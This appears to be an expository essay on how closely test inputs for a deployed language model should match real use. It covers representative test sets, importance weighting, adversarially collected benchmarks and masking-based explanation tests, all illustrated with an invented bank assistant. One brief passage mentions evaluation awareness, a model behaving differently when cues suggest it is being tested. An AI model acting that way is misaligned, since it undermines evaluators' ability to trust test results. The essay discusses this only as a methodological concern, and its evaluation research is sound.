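# In-distribution test inputs: why evaluations of a deployed model should resemble its real use, and when they should not

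## What in-distribution means for a test input

People evaluate a machine-learning model by scoring its answers to a set of test inputs and drawing a conclusion about the model from the score. An input is in-distribution when it belongs to some stated population of inputs, such as the messages users send to the model, and out-of-distribution when it does not. Evaluators of language models often use out-of-distribution inputs on purpose, by deleting words, swapping facts, or searching for inputs that make the model fail. Researchers disagree about how far the results apply to ordinary use.

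Suppose a bank uses a language model as a customer-service assistant, and its evaluators have these five inputs to hand (the bank and the customer are invented):

- A real query: "Why did you charge me an overdraft fee on my student account when my wages went in on Friday?"
- The same query with a common typing error, "overdarft" for "overdraft".
- The same query with "joint account" in place of "student account".
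- The same query with about half its words masked: "Why ___ you ___ me ___ overdraft ___ on ___ student ___ when ___ wages ___ in ___ Friday?"
- A string of random tokens, the words and word fragments into which a language model splits text: "plinth ured 48 of of lantern ;; ack".

A perturbation is a deliberate change to an existing input. The evaluators made the misspelt, joint-account and masked versions by perturbing the customer's question, but they made the token string from scratch.

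The joint-account version is also a counterfactual input, a copy with one thing changed, which evaluators use to see whether the output changes. Sometimes it should. If this bank gives students a free overdraft and joint holders none, the assistant should answer the two queries differently, but changing the customer's first name should make no difference. Changing exactly one thing is hard. *Dataset Interfaces* (Vendrow, Jain and colleagues, 2023) describes an image classifier that got only 2% of computer-generated pictures of plates on grass right. The plates in its training photographs usually held food, while almost all the generated plates were empty, so the low score did not isolate the effect of grass. On pictures that matched the training photographs more closely, grass lowered accuracy from 90% to 75%, while emptiness alone lowered it to 6%. Text has the same problem, because changing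 a fact in a sentence also changes the words. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends a paraphrase control, a harmless rewording of the same input that measures how much any edit changes the output.

An adversarial input is one that somebody chose or built because it makes the model fail. In *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, Scher and Trügler (2022) give the usual formal definition, which is the x′ that minimises the distance d(x′, x) from a starting input x subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x), where f is the model and d is a measure of distance fixed beforehand. (They also call this x′ a "counterfactual", but in tests of language models that word usually covers any one-fact edit, whether or not the output changes.) Whether an input is adversarial therefore depends on how somebody came by it. If evaluators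 try ten thousand misspellings and keep the one that makes the assistant promise a refund, that input is adversarial, though a customer may type the same string by accident. Scher and Trügler argue that resistance to the worst small change isn't necessarily a good measure of resistance to changes that arise by chance.

### Training distribution and deployment distribution

Whether a test input is "in-distribution" depends on which distribution is meant, where a distribution is the kinds of input and how often each occurs. The training distribution covers the inputs the model learned from, the deployment distribution covers the inputs it receives in actual use, and the test distribution covers the inputs used to evaluate it.

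An input can easily be inside the training distribution but outside the deployment distribution. A general-purpose language model is trained on a wide range of text, so a question about the causes of the First World War falls inside its training distribution, but hardly any customers will ask a bank's helpdesk that. Even the masked query may resemble something in the training data, since the web has many school worksheets with blanks to fill in. The reverse also happens. If the bank launches a student account in September under a made-up brand name, and the model's training data end in the spring, customers will write every day about an account whose name appears nowhere in the training data.

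Older work on testing neural networks mostly used the training distribution as its reference. In *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) trained a second model on the same images as the classifier under test, used it to estimate how probable each new test image was, and rejected the improbable ones as invalid. On average, they rejected 42% of the test images that three existing tools generated, and in the worst case they rejected all of them. "Valid" in that study means similar to the training images, which is reasonable when developers train a classifier on the kind of image it will later receive. *Distribution Awareness for AI System Testing* (2021) makes this assumption explicit, stating that the training data follow a distribution aligned with the system's task. The assumption fails when a developer trains a model on a large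 part of the web and a bank then uses it to answer overdraft complaints. *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (2021) does not make the assumption, because the distribution of real use may not match the training or test data and can change after deployment.

For a deployed model, a test input is in-distribution if it resembles the inputs the model gets in deployment, because the bank wants to predict the answers that future customers will get. If the assistant gives wrong answers about the new student account, a likely cause is that the account's name is missing from the training data, but the failure still counts in full. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, borrows the term "operational profile" from software engineering for the distribution of real use, and concludes that reliability is a property of a model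 together with its users. Two banks could run the same assistant and see quite different failure rates because their customers ask about different things.

### Plausible inputs and representative test sets

An input is plausible if it could occur in deployment. A test set is representative if each kind of input appears in it about as often as in deployment. Checking every item for plausibility does not make the set representative. If the bank's evaluators took 1,000 queries from the complaints folder, every query would be genuine, but overdraft disputes might make up 70% of the set and only 5% of the assistant's traffic.

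The mix of tasks can greatly affect a model's overall score. Zhao cites an earlier evaluation in which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. For the same model and questions, a plain weighted average gives 87% if nine in ten of a user's tasks resemble the easier test, and 59% if nine in ten resemble the harder one. The mixes in the earlier evaluation were hypothetical too, so these figures illustrate the size of the effect but don't measure anyone's actual use.

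Frequencies also matter within one kind of query. Customers can ask about the same overdraft fee in hundreds of ways, and Zhao points to an experiment in which the accuracy of a 2023 model, LLaMA-2-13B, differed by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. How often that would harm customers depends on which formats they use. One misspelt overdraft query is a plausible test input, but a test set in which every query has a misspelling is unrepresentative unless the bank's customers misspell something every time.

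More careful statistics won't correct a skewed test set. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in 2026 by the American standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the fixed questions of a benchmark (a standard test set) from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. This distinction is useful, but the wider population still consists of questions like the benchmark's, and the bank would need some reason to think that its customers ask such questions. In the European Union, Article 10 of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires testing data for high-risk systems to be "sufficiently representative" in view of the intended purpose and to take account of the setting in which the system is intended to be used.

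### From grammatical text to logged queries

An in-distribution constraint requires test inputs to be ones the model could plausibly receive in deployment. The loosest form requires only that the text be grammatical. A stricter form requires a perturbed input to keep the meaning of the original. *Double Perturbation* (2021) states that a valid new text example must maintain both grammar and meaning, and that this makes such examples harder to create for text than for images.

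A still stricter definition requires inputs to use the language of expected queries. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the best-practice document of an international network of government AI-testing bodies, takes a similar position. For a customer-facing application, it recommends that prompt format, interaction style and task complexity approximate real use as far as is practical. The strictest definition allows only queries from the deployment logs.

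| Input | Grammatical | Keeps the meaning | Language of expected queries | In the logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real query | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Misspelt query | no, strictly | yes | yes | perhaps |
| Joint-account query | yes | no | yes | perhaps |
| Masked query | no | only in part | no | very unlikely |
| Random tokens | no | no original to keep | no | very unlikely |

The forms are not neatly ordered from loose to strict. A grammar check rejects the misspelt query, which customers send all the time, but accepts "My overdraft married a Tuesday." Requiring preserved meaning excludes the joint-account query, although the evaluators changed its meaning on purpose and a customer could well have written it. The language of expected queries is probably the most sensible version for the bank's assistant, because it includes the misspelt and joint-account queries but still excludes the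 masks and the token string.

Masked text may be unusual for the model as well as for the bank. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) reports that inputs with important words masked or erased were often out-of-distribution for Gemma-it, an off-the-shelf chat model, while fluent rewrites from a text generator were not. That check measures whether an input is unusual for the model, not for any group of users, so it cannot show that a customer would send a fluent rewrite.

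Unnatural inputs may also lead a model to recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. NAAIMES warns that a model may behave differently when cues in the input suggest an evaluation, and such cues are unlikely to occur in real use.

Logged queries avoid much of this, but they have gaps. Zhao lists few records for some important groups of tasks, privacy limits, and selective user feedback. The bank's August logs also contain nothing about an account it launches in September. *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* proposes a measure of naturalness as a fallback when nobody can estimate how often individual inputs occur. The measure can help the bank judge whether an input is plausible, but not how many of its customers ask about mortgages.

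### Three claims that a test may support

How closely test inputs should resemble real use depends on what the evaluators want to conclude. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) reviewed 257 papers from four decades of language-technology research and found no single right answer to whether a test should sample typical inputs or probe for failures.

One possible claim is that the assistant performs well in its present use. In Zhao's hypothetical example, a customer-support service is accepted only if the upper 95% confidence bound on the probability of a serious failure in a billing-dispute conversation is below 2.5%. Supporting such a claim requires either a representative test set or known frequencies for reweighting an unrepresentative one. A count of the faults testers found is not enough, because some faults cause failures far more often than others.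 Zhao cites a classic study of IBM software in which about a third of the observed faults were of a kind that each caused a failure, on average, once in some 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred of those faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. Likewise, the bank could fix the assistant's failures on a hundred strange token strings without improving its service to customers.

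Other claims are about capability, which is what a model can do under stated conditions rather than how often it does it in use. To test capability, evaluators may use inputs very different from the bank's traffic. NAAIMES allows them to adjust prompts over successive runs when they want the upper bound of what a model can do. Inputs unlike the training data are especially useful because a correct answer is then harder to attribute to memorisation. The masked query is a good test of whether the model can restore missing words, but not of customer service.

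The bank may also want to claim that the assistant withstands attack. How often an input appeared in the past is a poor guide here because the attacker chooses the input. If appending the random tokens to a query made the assistant reveal another customer's balance, a thief would keep sending them for as long as they worked, and they would become part of the deployment distribution. A single successful attack can be strong evidence that the assistant is vulnerable. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares the hypothesis that a model can produce a given harmful output under some method of prompting with the hypothesis that it cannot. If the test procedure raises a false alarm with probability ε, a reproduced harmful output multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by 1/ε. When such outputs are rare, a clean result barely changes the odds, however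 many prompts the evaluators ran. But Kaur also says that test results can predict behaviour in deployment only if the test inputs represent deployment, so one successful attack does not give the bank a failure rate.

Most of the dispute over in-distribution testing is about evidence gathered for one of these claims but used to support another. For example, a 40% failure rate on masked queries does not mean that 40% of customers get wrong answers, and a 98% success rate on logged queries is weak evidence that the model will hold up against thieves.

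Supporters of the constraint argue that a deployed model's performance depends only on how well it answers the inputs it receives, so errors on masked queries or token strings are weak evidence of the quality of service customers get. *Distribution Awareness for AI System Testing* states that a failed test may result from a defect in the system or from an input that is irrelevant to the system's task.

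The main objection is that nobody can list in advance what a deployed model will receive, since attackers, rare events and new uses bring inputs that aren't in any log. If evaluators test only the inputs they expect, customers or attackers may be the first to find the model's failures on unexpected inputs.

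## Theory: when a test score carries over to deployment

A little algebra shows how far a change in the mix of inputs can move a model's error rate.

Let P be the deployment distribution and Q the test distribution, so that P(x) and Q(x) are the shares of input x in each. Let ℓ(x) be the loss on x, which is 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong one, and something in between for partial credit or for a model that is right only some of the time. The expected errors in deployment and in the test are

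R(P) = Σ P(x) ℓ(x) and R(Q) = Σ Q(x) ℓ(x),

where each sum runs over all possible inputs. Both formulas use the same ℓ, so they assume that an answer that is right in the test is also right in deployment. If the bank raises its overdraft fee after the test, that assumption fails, and even a perfectly representative test set will give the wrong error rate.

### How far apart the two errors can be

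The total variation distance between P and Q, written TV(P, Q), is half the sum of |P(x) − Q(x)| over all inputs. It is the share of the test set that evaluators would have to replace to give it the same mix as deployment, so it runs from 0 (identical mixes) to 1 (no inputs in common). For any loss between 0 and 1,

|R(P) − R(Q)| ≤ TV(P, Q).

The deployment error minus the test error is Σ (P(x) − Q(x)) ℓ(x). Since no loss exceeds 1, inputs that are more common in deployment than in the test raise this sum by at most their total excess probability, which is the total variation distance. Inputs that are more common in the test lower it by at most the same amount, so the two errors differ by no more than that distance.

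Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, use this bound to apply results from one test distribution to others close to it. If P is within one percentage point of Q, and evaluators have measured the error under Q to within one point, they know the error under P to within two points.

The bound holds for every model, so it has to allow for the worst one. Suppose the bank's assistant errs on 4% of test queries and the distance is 0.10. The deployment error could be anything from 0 to 14%. If the test set contains only masked queries that no customer would send, the distance is 1 and the bound allows any deployment error. The masked queries may still be informative, but the evaluators would need a further reason to think that failures on them predict failures on real queries.

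The difference between two models' errors can change more than either error alone, by up to twice the distance between the test and deployment distributions, because one error may rise while the other falls.

### A ranking that reverses

Suppose that 98% of the queries the bank receives are ordinary and 2% are garbled, with words missing or scrambled. The bank is choosing between two models and tests them on a set that is half garbled. (Assume that the ordinary test queries resemble the ordinary queries in deployment, and likewise for the garbled ones.)

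| Model | Error on ordinary queries | Error on garbled queries | Deployment error (2% garbled) | Test error (50% garbled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3% | 40% | 3.74% | 21.5% |
| B | 6% | 20% | 6.28% | 13% |

A's error rate in deployment is 0.98 × 3% + 0.02 × 40% = 3.74%, and B's is 0.98 × 6% + 0.02 × 20% = 6.28%. But B has the lower error rate on the test set. If the bank chose B on that basis, its customers would get 68% more wrong answers than with A.

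The total variation distance is 0.48. With only two kinds of query, the gap between test and deployment error is exactly this distance times the difference between the model's error rates on the two kinds. The gap is 0.48 × 37 = 17.76 points for A and 0.48 × 14 = 6.72 points for B. A model that handled garbled and ordinary queries equally well would get the same score on any mix. The ranking changes when garbled queries pass about 13% of the test set, so the evaluators could have oversampled them considerably and still picked the right model.

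The half-garbled test would suit a different deployment. If the bank put the assistant on a telephone line where speech recognition garbled half the queries, A's error rate would be 21.5% and B's would be 13%, so B would be the better choice.

Making the estimate more precise wouldn't correct the mix of queries. *Cer-Eval* (2025) shows that evaluators can often use fewer test points by checking results as they arrive and stopping once the estimate is precise enough. But even a million queries from the same half-garbled mix would only give a very precise estimate of 21.5%.

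### Recovering the deployment error by weighting

If evaluators know how common each kind of input is in deployment, they can correct the score by importance weighting. They multiply the loss on each test input by P(x)/Q(x) and average the results. Inputs that the test set over-represents count for less. The Q(x) in the weight cancels the Q(x) in the test average, which leaves R(P).

In the bank's test set, an ordinary query has weight 0.98/0.50 = 1.96 and a garbled one has weight 0.02/0.50 = 0.04. Out of 1,000 test queries, A should get about 15 of the 500 ordinary ones and 200 of the 500 garbled ones wrong. The weighted total is 15 × 1.96 + 200 × 0.04 = 37.4 errors per 1,000, or 3.74%. The same calculation gives 6.28% for B, which restores the correct ranking of A ahead of B.

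An input that never occurs in deployment has weight P(x) = 0, so the model's answer to it has no effect on the deployment error. This is perhaps the cleanest argument for an in-distribution constraint, because it doesn't assume that answers to unfamiliar inputs reflect arbitrary features of training. But it doesn't cover inputs that are merely rare, such as garbled queries, which have a small weight but still account for 0.8 of A's 3.74 points.

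Weighting cannot make up for deployment inputs that the test set leaves out. If 5% of September's queries concern the new student account and the test set has none, the weight for those queries would be 0.05 divided by zero. If the assistant errs on 4% of all other queries, its overall error rate is between 3.8% and 8.8%, and reweighting the existing results cannot narrow that range.

Large weights also make the estimate noisy. Suppose the bank's 1,000 test queries were 980 garbled and 20 ordinary. Each ordinary query would have a weight of 49, so one error on an ordinary query would add 4.9 percentage points to the estimate. Model A has a 54% chance of getting all 20 right, in which case its estimated error is about 0.8%. One mistake raises the estimate to about 5.7%, so a single run is nearly useless even though the estimate is correct on average.

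The average squared weight is a convenient measure of this noise. It is 1 when the test matches deployment, 1.92 for the half-garbled set and 48 for the set with 20 ordinary queries. For model A, 1,000 weighted queries from the half-garbled set are about as informative as 640 queries drawn at random from deployment. A mild skew toward garbled queries can help, because the test set then contains more of the queries that A tends to get wrong. A test set with about 7% garbled queries would estimate A's deployment error slightly more precisely than a random sample of the same size.

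All of this requires evaluators to know P, or at least how common each kind of query is, and gaps in deployment logs often make that difficult.

### One test for several environments

The bank may want to know the assistant's error in its app, on its telephone line and in its business accounts service, each with its own mix of queries. Wu and colleagues ask how many test inputs evaluators need to estimate the error in m such environments at once, each to within ε.

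If the environments have nothing in common, the number grows in proportion to m/ε², which is little better than testing each one separately. The proof gives every environment a single input of its own and sets the model's error on each input independently, just above or just below one half, so evaluators learn nothing about one environment from results in another. Estimating only the error in the worst environment is no easier, because the evaluators don't know in advance which one it is.

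Overlap between environments helps a great deal. The evaluators can draw one shared set of inputs and weight the results separately for each environment. The number they need is then at most proportional to

(1 + V) × log(m/δ) / ε²,

where δ is the accepted probability of missing the target accuracy. V, the χ²-radius, measures how well one test distribution can cover all the environments. For any candidate test distribution, take the average squared weight minus 1 for the environment it covers worst. V is the smallest value that any candidate achieves.

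If 2% of an app's queries are garbled and 50% of a telephone line's are, the best shared test set is 26% garbled, and V is about 0.30. With a hundred environments and V equal to 1, a shared test set needs about a fiftieth of the inputs that separate tests would need, according to the formula and ignoring constants. To limit the effect of occasional large weights, Wu and colleagues split the results into blocks, average each block and take the median of the averages.

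They also prove that the number must grow with log m in some cases, even when V is at most 1 and the evaluators choose each input in light of earlier results. Their proof that it must grow with V needs an extra condition on how the evaluators sample, and they leave open whether that condition is necessary. The guarantees cover average error in environments the evaluators can describe, and it is much harder to certify that a model never fails.

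### Test sets built from a model's failures

Some evaluators choose the test distribution by looking at the model's mistakes. In adversarial data collection, people write inputs for a model that answers them live, and the evaluators keep the ones it gets wrong.

Bowman (2022) points out in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* that if a model makes any errors, somebody can build a test set on which it scores zero. Model A gets 3.74% of the bank's queries wrong, so its accuracy on 1,000 of those failures is 0%. A model that failed once in a million queries would also score 0% on a set of its own failures. Because every imperfect model can get the same score this way, Bowman calls such absolute numbers "meaningless as measures of model capabilities."

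To recover A's failure rate of 3.74%, the evaluators need to know how many queries they checked to find the 1,000 failures. If they checked about 26,700 randomly chosen queries, they can divide 1,000 by that number. Requiring plausible inputs doesn't solve the problem, because all 1,000 failures could be real queries from the bank's logs. Weighting doesn't solve it either, because the set leaves out every query that A answers correctly.

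The argument also applies to people. Careful annotators sometimes disagree with the majority about the right label, often because the question has more than one reasonable reading. An annotator would score 0% on a test set made up only of items where they disagreed with the majority label.

Bowman argues more broadly that researchers use such results to understate what models can do, which he calls underclaiming. Crowdworkers wrote the examples in Adversarial NLI (ANLI) to fool particular models, but he found papers that cited ANLI scores without mentioning this. One of these papers used the scores to claim that language models ignore negation.

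Bowman also objects to citing old failures as if they applied to current models. In 2017, researchers added misleading sentences to a reading-comprehension test and cut the best system's score from 81 to 39. By 2019 a newer model scored 69 on the same altered test, but papers still cited the original result as a limitation of current systems. Bowman worries that companies whose systems visibly work will stop listening to researchers who say they don't, even when those researchers warn about real harms. He suggests that anyone reporting a failure should state which model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a similar model.

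### Whether such sets can rank models

A test set could be useless for absolute scores and still rank models correctly. Bowman treats ranking as a largely separate question in the underclaiming paper.

Bowman and Dahl (2021) argue in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that test sets built from a model's failures favor models that are "different without being better". Suppose two models each get 5% of deployment queries wrong, but never the same ones. On a set built from the first model's failures, the first scores 0% and the second scores 100%. Bowman and Dahl also warn that such a set can leave out tests of skills the targeted model has mastered, so a new model that lacks those skills is not penalized for it.

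*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested the ranking problem with 18 models and four datasets. It filtered the datasets with AFLite, a method that trains many simple classifiers on one model's internal representations and removes the examples that most of the classifiers get right. On one dataset, most of the models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model.

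The rankings depended on which model did the filtering. Almost every model fell in rank when the filter used its own base model, and none rose. Filtering with stronger models also left more examples on which human annotators had disagreed. Some of the instability may be noise, since models that all score between 35% and 45% can swap places over a few examples. On two of the datasets, stronger models still tended to rank higher. Phang and colleagues advise against using a model to measure the difficulty of a test set built against it, but they don't rule out adversarial test sets.

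Asking people to write new examples differs from filtering existing ones. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned crowdworkers to write questions either to fool a model or with no model involved. They mainly studied whether adversarial questions make good training data, but their results also bear on testing. BERT, a language model from 2018, gave exactly the right answer to 73.3% of the questions in the original evaluation set and to 0% of the questions that had fooled it. RoBERTa, a related model, scored 73.5% on the original set and 7.3% on the questions that had fooled BERT. RoBERTa did better on the second set at least partly because the workers had targeted BERT.

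Most of RoBERTa's drop from 73.5% appeared on new questions that workers wrote with no model involved, where it scored 32.7%. It scored 28.6% on a random selection of questions intended to fool BERT, whether or not they succeeded. Keeping only the successful attempts lowered the score by another 21 points. When Kaushik and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the new non-adversarial questions instead, it scored 74.4% on that kind of question but 51.0% on the original set, which suggests that the new questions were different, not just harder.

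The study also gives some support to the worry about missing skills. The evaluation set of questions that fooled BERT had 50 "when" questions, compared with 148 in the matching set that workers wrote without a model. BERT was probably good at dates, so workers had little reason to ask about them.

Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, defend adversarial collection, which their online platform supports. They argue that worst-case performance matters more than average performance for critical systems, and that ordinary benchmarks make models look better than they are. To avoid tailoring a test to one model, they recommend collecting failures from several models with different designs. They also recommend testing on every earlier round of data and on ordinary test sets, preferably naturally collected ones. They concede that adversarial collection risks producing unnatural inputs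 and cannot include models that don't exist yet.

These precautions should reduce the unfairness to any one model, but they don't turn the score into an estimate of deployment error. The score is an average over difficult examples, not a worst case, and its test distribution depends on which models the writers faced and what they thought to try. Dynabench also reports failures as a share of all attempts, which avoids the automatic zero. The share was 33% for natural language inference (judging whether one statement follows from another) and 44% for hate speech detection. But these attempts came from people who were trying to make the model fail, so a company can't use the figures to estimate how often its ordinary users will see an error.

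In his undated talk *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, Bowman goes further than in the underclaiming paper and says that adversarially collected test sets can measure neither absolute nor relative performance. He still accepts them for training, for analysing a model's behaviour and for comparing the robustness of a known set of models. That last exception brings him fairly close to Kiela and colleagues. The evidence from Phang and colleagues supports the narrower conclusion that rankings are least trustworthy when one of the models being compared, or a closely related model, helped to select the test.

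### Tests that make a model look too good

An unrepresentative test can also overstate performance. If the bank removed all garbled queries from its test set, A's measured error would be 3% instead of 3.74%. A model that failed on 1% of ordinary queries and 90% of garbled ones would have a test error of 1% but a deployment error of 2.78%. Although the total variation distance is only 0.02, the test would miss nearly two-thirds of this model's deployment errors.

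Bowman and Dahl say that standard crowdsourced datasets contain many repetitive, easy cases. Kiela and colleagues report that models scoring above 90% on two standard inference datasets scored no more than 50% on the later rounds of ANLI. Those rounds exaggerate the models' weakness for the reasons Bowman gives, so the gap does not measure how much the standard tests overstated the models' ability.

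Easy test sets also make good models hard to tell apart. According to Bowman and Dahl, a few thousand examples are typically enough to detect an improvement from 80% to 81%, but detecting one from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many. This is a good reason to include a larger share of difficult inputs than deployment contains, if the evaluators record how common each kind is in deployment and weight the results to match.

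Even a test built from real user questions can underestimate a model's error in future use. Bowman and Dahl note that what people ask a product depends on what they think it can do. If the bank's customers have learned that the assistant answers mortgage questions badly, they will stop asking them, and its measured error will fall even though the model hasn't improved. The lower figure is correct for current use, but it will be too low if the bank advertises mortgage advice and customers start asking again.

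## Experiments that delete or mask parts of the input

Inputs that no customer would send have no weight in an estimate of deployment error, but researchers who delete or mask words usually want to learn which parts of an input a model relied on for a particular answer. They call an explanation faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer, and they use deletion to check whether an explanation is faithful.

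The test starts with an explanation method, a procedure that rates how important each word was to the model's output. Evaluators remove the words with the highest ratings, run the model again and measure how far its confidence in the original answer falls. They read a large fall as a sign that the model relied on those words. Evaluators still use the test on language models. *DMDIntel* (2026), for example, replaces the most influential tokens with blank space and measures the drop in accuracy and confidence.

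Two common scores make this precise. Let ŷ be the label the model predicts for the full input x, and let p(ŷ | x) be its confidence in that label. Then

Sufficiency = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | only the marked words)

Comprehensiveness = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x without the marked words).

Suppose the bank has a small classifier that sends each query to the right team, and it is 0.90 confident that "Why did you charge me an overdraft fee?" belongs to the fees team. An explanation method marks "overdraft" and "fee". If the classifier is 0.80 confident given only those two words, Sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. If it is 0.35 confident given "Why did you charge me an ___ ___?", Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55. A good explanation has low Sufficiency and high Comprehensiveness, so this one looks fairly good. Evaluators usually average each score over several amounts of marked text, such as 5%, 10%,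 20% and 50% of the words.

### Lost information or an unfamiliar input

The classifier's confidence may have fallen because it relied on "overdraft fee" to route the query, or because a sentence with two blanks was unfamiliar, meaning unlike its training data ("out-of-distribution" in this literature). Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) raised this objection for image classifiers in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*.

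ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, got 76.68% of intact test photographs right. Its accuracy fell to 0.5% when a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph were replaced with a constant value. New models trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore held enough information to classify most of the images, so most of the original drop came from the altered images being unlike those the first model was trained on.

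Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). Evaluators remove the pixels that an explanation method rates highest from both the training and test images, train new models from scratch and measure the drop in accuracy. To check the procedure, the researchers made an artificial dataset with 16 features, only 4 of which mattered, and ranked the useless features as most important. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed features in this order, so the worst possible ranking looked informative. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 useless features were gone. On real photographs, several popular explanation methods did no better under ROAR than a random choice of pixels.

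ROAR has its own problems. The retrained model is not the model that the explanation was about, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, and the score can improve for reasons unrelated to either model. Song, Cha and Seo (2023, *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*) blurred the importance maps that explanation methods produced. Blurring cannot add information about the model, but it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons with one filter and in 74 of 81 with another. Blurring tends to make ROAR remove pixels in solid blocks, which destroys more of a picture than removing scattered pixels. On a dataset of bird photographs, retrained models were 71% accurate when a random half of the pixels was removed from each photograph, but 28% accurate when a random rectangle of the same area was removed.

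### What a masked prediction depends on

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, agree that unfamiliar inputs are a problem but reject Hooker and colleagues' reason. If evaluators hold one trained model fixed and replace some words, they know that the replacement caused any change in the output. A model trained on text with blanks might have answered differently, but it would not be the model being tested.

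Hase and colleagues argue that an explanation based on predictions for inputs unlike the training data tells readers something other than what they expect. Someone who reads that "overdraft" was important will assume that the classifier learned from its training data to treat the word as evidence. But training gives a model no guidance about inputs unlike any it has seen, so its predictions on them depend heavily on its prior (the tendencies that come from its design and training settings, not from the data) and on the random seed, which sets its starting weights and the order of its training examples. They call this mismatch social misalignment, a term from earlier work by Jacovi and Goldberg.

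They illustrate this with a classifier that judges the sentiment of single words. Its developers fine-tune BERT on a sentiment dictionary. To measure a word's importance, the developers replace it with the placeholder token MASK. Each input is only one word long, so the replaced input is always just MASK, and the classifier's prediction for MASK becomes the baseline for every word in the dictionary. MASK appeared in BERT's original training, but nothing in the dictionary indicates whether it is positive or negative.

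Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the classifier gives "wonderful" a 0.95 chance of being positive. If one random seed produces a model that gives MASK a 0.50 chance, the measured importance of "wonderful" is 0.45. If another seed produces a model that gives MASK a 0.90 chance, the importance is 0.05. The two models could make the same predictions on every real word and still produce very different importance scores.

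I find this more persuasive than the ambiguity objection, although the two are compatible. How much it matters also depends on the question being asked. If a privacy filter blanks out parts of customers' messages before the classifier reads them, the bank needs to know how the classifier handles blanks, whatever the cause of that behavior. Hase and colleagues leave for later work the question of how strongly seeds and priors influence explanations in practice.

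### Five ways to remove a word

Evaluators have to put something in place of a removed word, and Hase and colleagues compared five options:

- telling the model's attention mechanism to ignore the word
- replacing the word with MASK
- cutting the word out, which shortens the text
- replacing the numbers that represent the word inside the model with zeros
- averaging the model's predictions over several replacement words that another language model suggests.

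They trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa on two datasets, SNLI (natural language inference) and SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews). Then they removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens and compared accuracy across replacement methods. The choice of tokens to remove did not depend on the method, so they attributed differences in accuracy to how unfamiliar each kind of replacement was.

The two best methods were ignoring the word and replacing it with MASK. The better of the two beat the third-best method by up to 5.48 percentage points, and replacing words with zeros was up to 10.45 points worse than MASK. Averaging over suggested words was often more than 10 points worse than the best method, which is surprising because it produces the most natural text. However, the comparison was not quite even, because Hase and colleagues took a majority vote over ten random sets of removed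 words for the other four methods but used only one set for averaging, which was much slower.

More recent work on large language models also finds that the choice of replacement matters. *ICE* (2026) reports gaps of up to 44 percentage points between ways of replacing words. In 18 of 56 English tests that used deletion, the explanations were "anti-faithful" compared with randomised baselines. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to compare explanation methods only under identical perturbations. Doing so makes the comparison fair but doesn't establish which replacement gives the right answer.

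### Making masked inputs familiar

Hase and colleagues solve this by also training the model on masked inputs. Their method, Counterfactual Training, adds a copy of every example in a training batch, with the same label but with tokens removed at random so that only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% remain. Accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets, and the change ranged from a loss of about 1.5 points to a negligible gain. Accuracy on masked inputs rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between replacement methods almost disappeared.

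The explanation scores changed a great deal. The table gives some of them in percentage points.

| Dataset | Explanation method | Score | Ordinary training | Counterfactual Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | LIME | Sufficiency (lower is better) | 20.00 | 27.08 |
| SNLI | Anchors | Sufficiency (lower is better) | 11.93 | 30.96 |
| SNLI | Integrated Gradients | Sufficiency (lower is better) | 43.76 | 32.91 |
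| BoolQ | Random search | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 55.78 | 31.62 |

LIME fits a linear model to the classifier's predictions on many altered copies of an input. Anchors looks for a few words that almost always preserve the prediction. Integrated Gradients adds up the classifier's sensitivity to each word along a path from a blank input to the real one. Random search tries many random sets of words and keeps the best. On SNLI, Anchors had a better Sufficiency score than LIME under ordinary training but a worse one under Counterfactual Training. But a search method that Hase and colleagues introduced usually came first under both kinds of training.

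These differences don't measure how wrong the old scores were, because each column describes different models. Hase and colleagues' reply to Hooker also applies to their own method, because a model trained on masked inputs is not the model it replaces. Their method's advantage over ROAR is that a developer can deploy the new model and test explanations of that same model. The method doesn't help someone who wants to explain a model already in use and cannot retrain it.

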